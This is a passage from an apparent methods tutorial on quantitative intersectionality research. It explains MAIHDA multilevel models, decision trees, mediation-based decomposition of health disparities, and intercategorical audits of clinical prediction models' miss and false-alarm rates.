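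The last step is to look at the remaining stratum effects one by one. Evans and colleagues point out that the VPC and PCV would barely change if one stratum departed strongly from the main effects while the other 383 fit them, so they suggest plotting every uⱼ with its confidence interval. With 384 strata, about 19 ordinary 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance alone, and pooling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, Bell, Holman and Jones (2019) found in simulations that MAIHDA did better than conventional regression, but some stratum effects still looked statistically significant by chance when the model omitted real main effects or interactions.

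### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many health outcomes are not measurements but answers to a yes-or-no question. Evans and colleagues also counted each simulated person as diabetic if their result was 48 or higher, and modelled the probability πⱼ of diabetes in each stratum:

log(πⱼ / (1 − πⱼ)) = β₀ + uⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The second model adds the main effects to the right side, as before. Neither equation contains an individual term eᵢⱼ, so the analyst has to supply the variance within strata. The usual solution imagines a continuous tendency towards diabetes behind each yes or no, and assumes that individual differences in it follow the standard logistic distribution. That distribution has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, where π is now the ordinary mathematical constant:

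VPC = σ²ᵤ / (σ²ᵤ + 3.29)

The variance between strata was 0.39, and the variance partition coefficient (VPC), calculated from the unrounded variance, was 10.7%. After the analysts added main effects, the VPC fell to 0.9%, and the proportional change in variance (PCV) was 92.2%.

The 10.7% is a share of the variation in an underlying tendency toward diabetes that the model assumes. The same model gives a share of only about 5% when the share is calculated on the yes-or-no outcome itself. Analysts should therefore not compare a VPC from a logistic model directly with one from a linear model.

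As with ordinary interaction terms, the second model's stratum effects are on the additive scale in linear regression and on the multiplicative scale in logistic regression. The tutorial converts the results to probabilities by subtracting the prediction based on main effects alone from the full prediction. This makes them easier to read, but the main-effects prediction still combines effects multiplicatively. To find how many extra cases occur beyond the sum of the separate risk differences, a reader has to do the calculation from the predicted risks.

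In the simulated data, women generally had slightly lower odds of diabetes than men. But the stratum with the highest predicted rate, 40.5%, was Black women aged 60 or over who had not finished high school and had low to middle incomes. The lowest rate was 4.9%, among young white women with degrees and high incomes.

### Access to a doctor in Canada

*Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers* (He, Terry and colleagues, 2024) applied a multilevel logistic model to 241,445 adults from a national survey in Canada, where residents are entitled to publicly insured care. In the sample, 84.7% had a regular primary care provider. Crossing gender, age, immigration status, race and income gave 320 strata large enough to analyse.

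The VPC was 23.2%, unusually high for this kind of study. Adding main effects reduced it to 5.9%, which implies a PCV of about 79%. When the team added the characteristics one at a time, age alone accounted for 48% of the variance between strata and immigration status for 18%. Income, race and gender each accounted for 5% or 6%.

The predicted chance of having a provider ranged from 39.7% for young, low-income Black men who had immigrated within the past ten years to 98.4% for older, high-income South Asian women who had immigrated earlier. The gap is large enough to matter whatever its cause, but the exact ranking is much less certain. The interval for the lowest stratum ran from 29% to 51%, which includes the estimates for several other strata. The interval for the highest ran from 51% to almost 100%. For older, middle-income Latin American women who were not immigrants, it ran from 0%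 to 100%, so the survey provided almost no information about them.

Privacy rules prevented the team from publishing the size of each stratum, so readers can't tell how much each estimate depends on the group's own answers and how much on pooling. The survey also did not distinguish people who lacked a doctor because of barriers from those who had not looked for one. Since age accounts for so much of the variance, some of the 23.2% may reflect healthy young adults who saw no need for a doctor. The study excluded Indigenous respondents because their sample was small and unrepresentative, and it did not cover the territories.

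### Why a high-risk group can be a poor target

*Discriminatory accuracy* is how well the strata separate people who have a condition from people who don't. The VPC is one measure of it. With yes-or-no outcomes, researchers can also calculate the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen person with diabetes belongs to a stratum with a higher diabetes rate than the stratum of a randomly chosen person without it. The tutorial's AUC was a modest 0.68.

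Strata can have clearly different averages even when their individual members overlap a lot. With the invented variances of 7 and 90 used earlier, two strata whose true averages are one between-stratum standard deviation above and below the overall average differ by 5.3 points. If one person is drawn at random from each, the person from the stratum with the lower average has the higher blood sugar about 35% of the time.

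This overlap makes it inefficient to direct a programme at one whole group. The tutorial's highest-risk stratum had 114 people, of whom about 46 would have diabetes at the predicted rate. A clinic that offered screening only to this stratum would invite about 68 people without diabetes and miss thousands with diabetes in other strata. Holman and Walker warn that targeting can also stigmatise a group.

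A low VPC is a reason to doubt that a group label is a good basis for decisions about individuals, but it is not evidence that inequality is small. Evans and colleagues cite a study of birthweight in New York City in which the VPC for single births was only 2.9%, yet the predicted averages of the highest and lowest strata differed by 388 grams, a clinically important gap. The VPC was low because birthweight varies a great deal for other reasons. A hospital can reasonably respond by offering help to everyone, and more where the need is greatest.

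A high VPC does not prove injustice either. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* (Hutchinson, Darko and colleagues, 2026) divided 452,339 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, into 320 strata. The VPC was 6.5% for body mass index and 25.2% for an index of fat mass alone, but sex was one of the characteristics defining the strata, and women average much more body fat than men (10.2 against 7.2 on the index). When the team classified people as obese using separate thresholds for women and men, the VPC was 9.9%.

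The study also shows why researchers should report the PCV alongside the VPC. Interactions made up 26.5% of the variation between strata in body mass index, but only 3.5% for fat mass, where the difference between the sexes dominated. Among Black men in very deprived neighbourhoods, those with higher household incomes had a higher body mass index, a pattern that main effects alone would hide.

### The dispute over stratum effects

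Evans and colleagues treat the stratum effects in the second model as interactions. In *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*, Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) questioned what these effects mean. As He and colleagues summarise the argument, the main effects in MAIHDA describe a population in which all strata are the same size. A stratum effect then measures how far a stratum departs from a pattern that may not exist in any real population.

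The missed-diagnosis example shows what is at stake. Black women's risk stays at 30%, and only the basis for the expected risk changes.

| Basis for Black women's expected risk | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate differences from white men | 25% | 5 points |
| Main effects, with 100 Black women and 1,000 people in each other group | About 26% | About 4 points |
| Main effects, with all four groups counted equally | 28.75% | 1.25 points |

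With equal counting, white men also have an excess of 1.25 points, although they have the lowest risk. Calling this excess an "intersectional disadvantage" would mislead readers.

In practice, MAIHDA only partly evens out the influence of large and small strata. If the variance is 0.7 between strata and 90 within them, a stratum of 1,000 people has about 12 times as much influence on the main effects as a stratum of 10, compared with 100 times as much in ordinary regression.

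Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020), in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*, replied that the method is parsimonious and gives reliable results when many characteristics intersect. They set out three purposes for the analysis: comparing averages, measuring variation within and between strata, and estimating interactions. The objection applies mainly to the third. It matters little for the predicted average of each stratum, because the prediction for a stratum with plenty of data stays close to the observed average whatever the main effects predict.

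He and colleagues, including Lizotte, followed this reasoning and reported predicted probabilities without interpreting the stratum effects. That seems the safer practice. Analysts who report stratum effects should explain that these are departures from the model's main effects and could change if the study included different strata.

Wilkes and Karimi (2024), in *What does the MAIHDA method explain?*, made a broader objection. They argued that a stratum such as "poor Black women" is only a summary of individual characteristics, like socioeconomic status, whereas a neighbourhood is a context that people live in. MAIHDA uses those characteristics twice, once to define the strata and once as main effects. They concluded that this creates collinearity, so the model cannot properly separate overlapping variables, and they recommended ordinary regression.

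The collinearity objection is the weaker part of their case. Researchers who study pupils in schools routinely include the type of school as well as an effect for each school, and their models have the same structure. MAIHDA assumes that the stratum effects are scattered around zero, so the main effects capture whatever follows a common pattern and the stratum effects capture the rest. Without that assumption, the model could not estimate 384 stratum effects alongside the main effects.

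The data can't settle whether a stratum is a context, because that is a question about society. Evans, Borrell and colleagues replied in *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach* (2024), and in *Using Multilevel Models for Intersectional Inequities Research (MAIHDA)* (2026), Evans continues to defend treating strata as positions within systems of oppression. The estimates are the same whichever side is right. For choosing between the methods in practice, it matters more which one gets closer to the true values in small groups.

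### How decision trees divide people

Decision trees are another way to handle many combinations of characteristics. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* describes the basic procedure. The software splits the whole sample by the characteristic, such as age, that best separates people with different outcomes. It then finds the best split within each part, and stops when further splits would add nothing useful. Everyone in the same final group gets the same estimate. A tree might split younger people by income and older people by race, so it can find interactions that nobody specified in advance.

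The main types differ in how they choose and stop:

- CART (classification and regression trees) chooses splits that make each part as uniform as possible, then removes branches that do not improve predictions on data held back for testing.
- CTree (conditional inference trees) and CHAID (chi-square automatic interaction detection) split only when a statistical test finds a significant difference.
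- A random forest builds hundreds of trees on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions.

Because a tree makes one split at a time, it can miss a pattern that no single characteristic reveals. In the first section's four-group example, the miss rate was 25% for each sex and each race, but either 40% or 10% for each combination of sex and race. Splitting by sex or race alone would produce groups with the same miss rate, so a tree of the first two types would probably stop and report 25% for everyone. MAIHDA would find variation between the four groups, and main effects would explain none of it. Bauer and colleagues also note the opposite risk, that trees may make arbitrary splits that do not appear in other datasets.

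### Which method is most accurate

Mahendran and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with 192 combined groups. The outcome affected about 15% of people in some scenarios and 3% in others, and the total sample ranged from 2,000 to 200,000. They ran each combination of outcome frequency and sample size 1,000 times and measured the average error across groups, giving small and large groups equal weight.

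| Method | Smaller samples | Larger samples |
|---|---|---|
| MAIHDA | Among the most accurate | Accurate |
| Main-effects regression | Similar to MAIHDA | Less accurate than most |
| CTree and CHAID | Moderately accurate | Accurate |
| Random forest | Among the least accurate | Accurate except in one scenario |
| Cross-tabulation and full interaction regression | Among the least accurate | Accurate |
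| CART | Poor | Poor |

MAIHDA has no advantage over main-effects regression in small samples because the data contain little information about interactions. With 2,000 people and an outcome that affects 3%, there are about 60 cases across 192 groups, so MAIHDA's estimates end up close to the main-effects predictions. As data accumulate, its estimates move away from those predictions, which gives it an advantage over a model limited to main effects.

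CART did badly because it almost never split the data, so it often gave all 192 groups the same estimate. One of the six variables had no effect on the outcome, but CTree and CHAID still split on it, and did so more often as the sample grew. In one scenario with 200,000 people, CTree used the irrelevant variable in 45% of runs and CHAID in 67%. The performance of random forests also depended on the type of outcome. In the team's earlier simulations with a continuous outcome, they were among the most accurate methods in small samples.

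The team then applied the methods to high blood pressure in 9,576 Americans, divided into 60 groups. For Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line, the estimated rate was 76.5% with main-effects regression and 65.3% with MAIHDA. For Hispanic women of the same age below the poverty line, the estimates were 50.5% and 60.3%. The true rates are unknown, but differences of about 10 points could change which group a health department prioritizes.

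More recent comparisons also favour MAIHDA. Van Dusen, Cian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, ran a simulation based on American students' physics test scores. Leckie and colleagues report that MAIHDA's second model outperformed simple group averages in this simulation, and that its advantage grew as the groups became smaller.

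Leckie and colleagues used formulas instead of simulations to calculate how far each method distorts the variance between groups. With a VPC of 15%, a PCV of 90% and ten people in every group, their formulas imply that simple averages overstate the true variance by 57%, which greatly exaggerates inequality. MAIHDA's first model understates it by 36%, and the second by about 9%.

These results depend on the assumption that the true differences between groups follow the second model, with main effects and moderate, normally distributed departures from them. Leckie and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that real data resemble it more than the alternatives, and the usual range of PCVs supports them. The assumption is least safe for a small group whose experience is unlike that of any other, which is the kind of group Crenshaw wrote about. The observed average may be the only sign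 of that group's problem, and readers could see it in the table that Evans and colleagues recommend publishing, which lists every stratum with its size, observed average and pooled estimate.

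## Explaining why groups differ

Good estimates can show a hospital that Black women wait longest for treatment, but not what it should change. Bauer and Scheim called for analytic studies to find the process behind such a gap. These studies usually examine a *mediator*, a factor on the path between group membership and the outcome, such as discrimination or whether a doctor orders a test.

A mediator can widen a gap because one group encounters it more often, or because it does that group more harm. *How Can Quantitative Analysis Be Used to Improve Occupational Health* repeats Bauer's example of name-calling, which may affect an upper-class white man differently from a racialized woman who has a history of oppression and works in a precarious job. Researchers seldom test either possibility. In nutrition, the review *The Extent, Range, and Nature of Quantitative Nutrition Research* counted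 three studies that tested for unequal exposure and five that tested for unequal effects.

### Splitting a gap into three parts

Bauer and Scheim adapted a method by VanderWeele that measures both at once. It could be applied, for example, to a survey that asks Black women and white men about discrimination and psychological distress.

| | White men | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Often face discrimination | 20% | 60% |
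| Distressed, among those who rarely face it | 10% | 12% |
| Distressed, among those who often face it | 20% | 37% |
| Distressed overall | 12% | 27% |

The gap between Black women (B) and white men (W) is 15 percentage points. We can split it using Y(g, h), the share of group g who would be distressed if they faced discrimination as often as group h does. Y(B, B) is 27% and Y(W, W) is 12%, the rates in the survey. The other two combinations are hypothetical. If 20% of Black women often faced discrimination, Y(B, W) would be 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 37 = 17%. If 60% of white men did, Y(W, B) would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16%.

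| Component | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect | Y(B, W) − Y(W, W) | 17 − 12 = 5 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(W, B) − Y(W, W) | 16 − 12 = 4 |
| Mediated interaction | Y(B, B) − Y(B, W) − Y(W, B) + Y(W, W) | 27 − 17 − 16 + 12 = 6 |
| Total | Y(B, B) − Y(W, W) | 15 |

*Multiple Mediators* (De Stavola, 2014) gives the same sum in general form. The pure direct effect is the gap that would exist if Black women faced discrimination only as often as white men. The pure indirect effect is what the extra discrimination would add if it harmed Black women no more than it harms white men. The mediated interaction arises because discrimination harms Black women more, raising their distress by 25 points, compared with 10 for white men.

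Part of the 5-point direct effect here comes from discrimination. Even at white men's level of exposure, a fifth of Black women would often face discrimination, and each would suffer more from it. VanderWeele's later four-way version, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out, divides the 5 points into 2 that would remain if nobody often faced discrimination and 3 that come from the greater harm. Unequal harm therefore accounts for 9 of the 15 points, not 6.

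In their own survey, Bauer and Scheim compared 12 combinations of ethnoracial group and sexual or gender minority status, using the Intersectional Discrimination Index to measure day-to-day discrimination in the past year. White respondents who were not sexual or gender minorities reported the least, so they became the reference group, and *Methods for analytic intercategorical intersectionality in quantitative research* estimates the three components for each of the other 11 groups. Choosing the reference group this way is better than choosing it out of habit, because the analysis then examines what would happen if everyone faced as little discrimination as they did.

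The survey averaged only about 210 respondents per group, which is few for estimating both how often discrimination occurs and how much harm it does. Distress may also make people more likely to notice or remember slights. If so, part of the apparent effect of discrimination on distress is actually an effect of distress on reported discrimination.

### How much of a gap would remain

In *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) ask the more practical question of how much of a disparity would remain if one factor had the same distribution in the disadvantaged group as in the reference group. In the survey example, 5 points would remain and 10 would disappear.

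In the simple blood test example from the section on scales, adjusting for the test hid the gap in missed diagnoses. But the same calculation shows that ordering the test as often for Black women as for white men would close the gap, provided that the test itself causes the difference in misses.

The calculation is rarely this simple with real data, because other factors influence both the mediator and the outcome. The economist Roland Fryer found that controlling for scores on a military aptitude test removed 72% of the gap in log wages between Black and white Americans, and all of the gap in self-reported health. But childhood poverty can lower both test scores and adult wages. Among the men in the data that Jackson and VanderWeele reanalysed, who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979, almost half of the Black men had grown up in poverty, compared with about a tenth of the white men.

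Ordinary mediation analysis handles this by comparing men with similar childhoods. It therefore asks what would happen if poor Black children had the scores of poor white children, which are already low. It also leaves out the part of the gap that comes from Black children being poor more often. Jackson and VanderWeele wanted to adjust for childhood poverty without pretending to have abolished it. Leaving out age and other background variables, their formula is:

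remaining gap = Σ E[Y | Black, x, m] × P(m | white) × P(x | Black) − E[Y | white]

Here Y is the outcome, x is childhood circumstances and m is the test score, and the sum runs over every combination of x and m. The analyst keeps Black men's own distribution of childhood circumstances, P(x | Black), but gives them white men's distribution of test scores, P(m | white). The analyst then predicts the outcome for each combination and takes the weighted average.

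The initial gap was −0.41 in log wages, meaning that Black men earned roughly a third less.

| Factor made equal | Remaining gap in log wages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores | −0.14 | 66% |
| Both | −0.11 | 74% |

Test scores look like the better target, but the figure of −0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about −0.34 to zero. When the researchers equalised years of schooling instead of test scores, the reduction was only 27% for wages and 16% for physical health. A government that responded to the test-score result by keeping pupils in school longer might therefore achieve very little.

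### Extending the method to combined groups

*Explaining intersectionality through description, counterfactual thinking, and mediation analysis* (Jackson, 2017) applied the idea to race and childhood class together, using men in their twenties from a later cohort. Black men from poorer families had a joint disparity of −0.29 in log wages compared with white men from better-off families. Giving every group the test scores of the better-off white men would reduce this disparity to −0.21. That would still be larger than the initial gap of −0.16 for both Black men from better-off families and white men from poorer ones. The joint disparity was close to the sum of the separate race and class disparities throughout.

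Applying the method to combined groups takes little extra work. Jackson suggests keeping only the two groups being compared and coding membership as 1 or 0. Standard mediation software can then run the analysis. For the excess, the analyst repeats this for each singly disadvantaged group and subtracts those results from the first.

Economists have long used a related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. It fits a separate regression in each group and divides the gap into an "explained" part, due to differences in the groups' characteristics, and an "unexplained" part, due to differences in how those characteristics relate to the outcome in each group. *Decomposing mental health inequities* used it to compare ethnic minority women with the rest of the UK population. The main model attributed 85% of the 1.83-point gap in mental health scores to characteristics such as home ownership, but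 another specification attributed only 38% to them.

That instability is a reason not to treat the explained share as the improvement a policy would bring. Jackson and VanderWeele show that this reading is valid only when the analyst has adjusted for everything that confounds the effect of the characteristic in question. An explained difference can also be unjust. If landlords and lenders discriminate, for example, a difference in home ownership is part of the injustice even when it explains some of the gap between groups.

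### What the estimates assume

The central assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding between the mediator and the outcome, meaning that nothing unmeasured influences both within each group among people with the same measured background. In the survey example, insecure work could expose people to discrimination and also distress them through low pay. An analyst who omitted insecure work would attribute some of the harm from low pay to discrimination. To equalise childhood circumstances as well, Jackson and VanderWeele need the same assumption about the effect of those circumstances on the outcome. They acknowledge that omitting parents' occupation could bias their results.

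Adjusting for insecure work is also difficult, because racism may be one reason people have such jobs. Standard mediation software assumes that group membership has not affected the variables it adjusts for, and Jackson warns of bias when it has. The solution, similar to the one for childhood poverty above, is to use job security when estimating the effect of discrimination but leave each group's distribution of jobs unchanged.

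The data must also contain the comparisons that the formula requires, a condition called *positivity*. *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) states this condition for Black women, some of whom must have each observed value of the mediator at every level of the background variables. If every low-paid Black woman in a survey often faced discrimination, the survey could not show how low-paid Black women fare when they face it less often, and any estimate would come from the model's assumptions.

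Analysts cannot prove from their data that they have measured every confounder. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) offers methods for checking how robust a result is to an unmeasured one. If a weak unmeasured confounder could erase an estimated reduction of 10 points, the estimate is a poor basis for spending money.

Many researchers do not state their assumptions. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* examined nine mediation studies. None clearly stated whether it was splitting a causal effect of race into parts or estimating how a disparity would change, and only four discussed the assumptions behind the analysis.

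### Whether race or gender can be a cause

The distinction those nine studies left unclear matters because many statisticians deny that race has a causal effect at all. They follow Paul Holland's principle of "no causation without manipulation", under which a cause must be something someone could in principle change. No experimenter can assign race, and it is unclear what changing it would involve. A woman who had been white from birth might have had different parents, grown up in another neighbourhood and attended another school, so more than her race would be different.

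Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory*, argue instead that researchers can read some characteristic claims about intersectionality as claims about the causal effects of belonging to several categories at once. Drawing such a claim as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, makes it precise enough to test.

Another answer is to break race into parts. Jackson and VanderWeele mention skin colour, how others perceive it, cultural context and genetic background. Experimenters can change some of these, or at least the signals of them, as Pedulla did by varying the names on job applications. Such experiments measure the effect of perceived race on one decision, which is a small part of the effects of race over a lifetime.

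Jackson and VanderWeele avoid taking sides. They need only the mediator to be a cause, because they ask how a disparity would change if someone changed the mediator. The disparity can be a plain difference between groups. Schwartz, in a commentary, took their earlier paper on joint disparities to treat race as a cause, and Jackson replied that they had meant the historical legacy of racism, including slavery and segregation. But Jackson also conceded that the idea of a disparity always involves counterfactuals, since anyone who calls a difference avoidable is imagining a world without it.

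The same number can mean different things under the two positions. *Do Different Patterns of Employment Quality Contribute to Gender Health Inequities* compares women and men with job quality held at men's levels, and interprets the difference as the effect of gender that does not operate through job quality. Jackson and VanderWeele would call it the gap that remains after equalising job quality. Their interpretation requires fewer assumptions, and a health department choosing a programme loses nothing by adopting it. But a court deciding whether a particular woman's race changed her treatment needs an answer to the causal question that Jackson and VanderWeele set aside.

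Their reply also means that researchers must specify a clear intervention on the mediator rather than on race. "Order the blood test for every patient with these symptoms" is clear, but Jackson admits that equalising job skills is vague because there are several ways to do it. Equalising discrimination is vaguer still, since a complaints procedure and a change in hiring might both lower the same survey score but affect distress differently. A large estimated reduction is therefore a reason to design and test a specific programme, but it does not predict what that programme would achieve.

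### Causal paths that operate only for some groups

Bright and colleagues use the term *switch intersectionality* for cases where a factor affects an outcome only in certain combined groups, because belonging to the group switches the causal path on. Unlike a differential construct, the factor can be present and mean the same thing in every group.

Suppose 30% of white men and 30% of Black women in an emergency department complain forcefully about pain. Staff treat 10% of white men late, whether they complain or not. They also treat 10% of quiet Black women late, but they see Black women who complain as angry and treat 30% of them late. The overall rate of late treatment for Black women is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16%, which is 6 points above the rate for white men.

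Complaining accounts for the whole gap, but equalising how often the groups complain would achieve nothing because they already complain equally often. The remedy is to change how staff respond. The three-way method would assign all 6 points to the pure direct effect, so an analyst could easily conclude that complaints were irrelevant. The four-way version would assign them to interaction, and a simple table of late treatment by group and complaint would also show the pattern.

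The nutrition review describes an American study in which darker skin was associated with higher odds of obesity among women but not among men. Differences in income and economic hardship accounted for part of the association among women, but perceived stress and discrimination did not. The result suggests that the association exists only among women but does not establish this, because failing to find an association among men is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between women and men.

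### When the mediator is a model's alert

The same methods can show whether a clinical model contributes to unequal care. For example, with a sepsis score that alerts staff, the combined group is the exposure, late treatment is the outcome and the alert is the mediator. The hypothetical figures below cover only patients who had sepsis.

| | White men | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| The model raised an alert | 80% | 60% |
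| Treated late, with an alert | 10% | 30% |
| Treated late, without an alert | 50% | 60% |
| Treated late overall | 18% | 42% |

The model misses 40% of the Black women and 20% of the white men, and such a gap can occur even when a model fits its data well. An audit of error rates would only report the gap and recommend a better model. The decomposition lets the hospital compare remedies.

| Change for Black women | Treated late | Gap with white men |
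|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 24 points |
| The model raises alerts as often as for white men | 36% | 18 points |
| Staff respond to alerts as quickly as for white men | 30% | 12 points |
| Both | 20% | 2 points |

Correcting the model alone would remove only a quarter of the gap. The pure indirect effect is 8 points, but a mediated interaction of −2 reduces this to 6. The interaction is negative because staff respond more slowly to alerts for Black women, so an alert lowers late treatment by 30 points among Black women and 40 among white men.

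These figures assume that the alert causes the faster treatment. In real records, sicker patients are more likely both to trigger an alert and to receive prompt care without one, so severity is a confounder. Late blood results are another, since they can hold up the model and the doctor alike. An analysis therefore needs:

- the time at which each patient developed sepsis, judged without reference to the alert
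- the times of the alert, of the staff's response and of treatment
- the symptoms and test results available to the model and to staff at each point
- the hospital, ward and staffing level
- reliable data on each category that defines the groups
- patients whose sepsis the model missed, including those whom doctors diagnosed late.

Positivity is harder to satisfy than usual because a model that raises an alert above a fixed threshold treats patients with identical inputs identically. Once the analyst has adjusted for every input, no patient with an alert can be matched to a patient without one. The hospital needs another source of variation. It might have run the model silently for several months before showing alerts to staff, in which case the analyst can use patients from that period who scored above the threshold as the comparison. Another option is to compare patients just above and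 just below the threshold, although the result applies only to patients near it. Both approaches require enough patients from each combined group, and a single hospital may not have them.

*Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?* used the four-way decomposition to examine how farming and nutrition programmes in Odisha, India, affected differences in diet between combined groups of women. Participation has much the same role in this analysis as the alert in the previous one. The study distinguished between unequal participation, unequal benefit among participants, and the two acting together. Organisers can address unequal participation by recruiting more women from the groups that stayed away, but that would not help much if those women gained little from taking part. A hospital faces the same choice between raising more alerts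 and making each alert lead to treatment.

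## Measuring a clinical model's errors in combined groups

A hospital that suspects a model of contributing to unequal care first needs to know how often the model is wrong, and for whom. An intercategorical audit tabulates the model's errors for every combined group. The auditor makes the most important choices before filling in the table.

### From a decision to a table of errors

The right measure depends on what the hospital does with the model's output. Suppose a radiology department uses a model to sort chest X-rays and moves those labeled "no finding" to the back of the queue. The most serious harm is delay for someone who is ill, so the auditor should compare miss rates. For other uses, false positives or calibration may matter more. The AUC can't replace any of these measures, because it describes how a model ranks patients across all thresholds, and a hospital uses only one.

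The threshold expresses a trade-off between the two kinds of error. Of 100 patients with a risk of 20%, about 80 are healthy and 20 are sick, so flagging them produces four false alarms for each case found. A department that would accept four false alarms to find one more case, but no more than four, should set its threshold at 20%. For any threshold t:

t / (1 − t) = harm of one false alarm / benefit of one case found

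Using a 50% threshold assumes that one false alarm does as much harm as finding one case does good. Few doctors would accept that assumption when the disease is deadly and the follow-up test is cheap. The auditor should use the threshold the hospital will use, and set it before looking at results by group, because changing the threshold can shrink or enlarge gaps between groups.

The table should give counts as well as rates. For each combined group, it should list the number of sick patients and how many the model missed, the number of healthy patients and how many the model flagged, and the average predicted risk beside the observed rate of disease. The counts show readers which rates come from too few patients to trust.

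### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had this kind of sorting in mind in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on three American collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They then measured how often the networks labelled ill patients "no finding". The paper reports this miss rate for disease as a false-positive rate, because an ill patient with that label is a false positive for "no finding".

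In the collection from a Boston hospital, the network missed disease more often in women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid. It also missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The highest miss rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid, although the smallest combined groups did not always have the highest rates. In the collection from the National Institutes of Health, the network instead missed disease most often in men and people over 80. The test data from that collection included very few people over 80, and the institutes' hospital admits only patients with illnesses that the institutes are studying.

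These networks learned from X-rays labelled with diseases. Newer systems can learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, which gave researchers some reason to hope they would inherit less bias from human labelling. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one such system, CheXzero, on five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In the Boston images, the rate at which CheXzero labelled ill patients "no finding" was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The rate was also raised for Black women. A conventional network trained on labels had larger gaps than CheXzero on the Boston data but generally smaller ones on the other four collections, so learning without labels did not reliably narrow the gaps.

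Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from Stanford. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better. Its AUC for detecting an enlarged central chest area, for example, was 0.917. But its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did, especially between white men and Black women.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The team set the model's threshold to minimise the sum of its miss rate and false-positive rate, not to match the radiologists' overall miss rate. Anyone who misses few patients overall cannot have a large gap in miss rates between groups, so radiologists who flag patients more readily would look fairer for that reason alone. Three radiologists are also too few to represent the profession.

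### Deaths in intensive care

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) audited a model that predicts death in intensive care, using records from the same Boston hospital. They crossed five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance to form 30 combined groups. The test data covered 4,400 stays and 494 deaths, and the classification threshold was 50%. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published for five of the groups.

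| Combined group | Deaths missed | False alarms among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 1 of 18 (6%) | 11 of 95 (12%) |
| Black women, other insurance | 3 of 5 (60%) | 19 of 101 (19%) |
| White women, Medicare | 25 of 86 (29%) | 133 of 594 (22%) |
| White men, Medicare | 22 of 101 (22%) | 160 of 696 (23%) |
| Women of "other" ethnicity, Medicare | 2 of 24 (8%) | 39 of 105 (37%) |

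The model missed 8 of 41 deaths among Black patients as a whole, or 20%. That figure doesn't show the contrast between the first two rows, but the 60% is imprecise, because one more or one fewer missed death would change it by 20 points. The false-alarm rates are better evidence that a combined figure can mask differences between subgroups. The rate was 28% for all patients of "other" ethnicity but ranged from 21% to 37% across four of their larger subgroups, each with more than 100 patients.

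The table describes the model after the team tried to improve it by *demographic rebalancing*. They drew the same number of training patients from every combined group, regardless of outcome, and used them to retrain only the last part of the network. The median false-positive rate fell from about 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare, and from about 23% to 18% for the other two insurance groups. The model still identified about 80% or more of deaths in each insurance group. Rebalancing reduced false alarms with little apparent loss in detecting deaths, but it did not make false-positive rates equal, since groups with the same number of patients can differ in their death rates and in how predictable those deaths are.

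Another method, reweighting, changes how much each training patient counts, and its results show how misleading a single measure can be. It brought false alarms close to zero in every group, which would look like near-perfect equality judged by false alarms alone. But the reweighted model predicted only about 15% to 45% of deaths across the ethnic groups, against roughly 70% to 96% for the other versions. Its overall accuracy was still high because most patients survive, and a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been right 89% of the time.

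The published rates also show a problem with calibration. The rebalanced model flagged about 780 white patients, each with a predicted risk of death of at least 50%, but only about 230 of them (29%) died. The model therefore greatly overestimated their risk, and the 50% threshold does not represent the trade-off it appears to. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between versions of the model for actual use would require a clinically meaningful threshold or explicit weights for each kind of error.

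### How one calibrated model produces two miss rates

A model's miss rates can differ between two groups even when its risk estimates are equally accurate for both. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 60%, and both figures are exactly right for older women and for younger women. The hospital flags anyone above 20%. Each group has 1,000 women, and the groups differ only in how many women have the 60% risk.

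| | Older women | Younger women |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a risk of 10% | 600 (60 sick) | 900 (90 sick) |
| Women with a risk of 60% | 400 (240 sick) | 100 (60 sick) |
| Sick women missed | 60 of 300 (20%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Healthy women flagged | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |

The model misses 60% of sick younger women and 20% of sick older women, although a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. Most sick younger women come from the large low-risk group, where the model cannot distinguish them from healthy women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this problem *infra-marginality*. Error rates average over everyone above or below the threshold, including people far from it, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the quality of the decisions.

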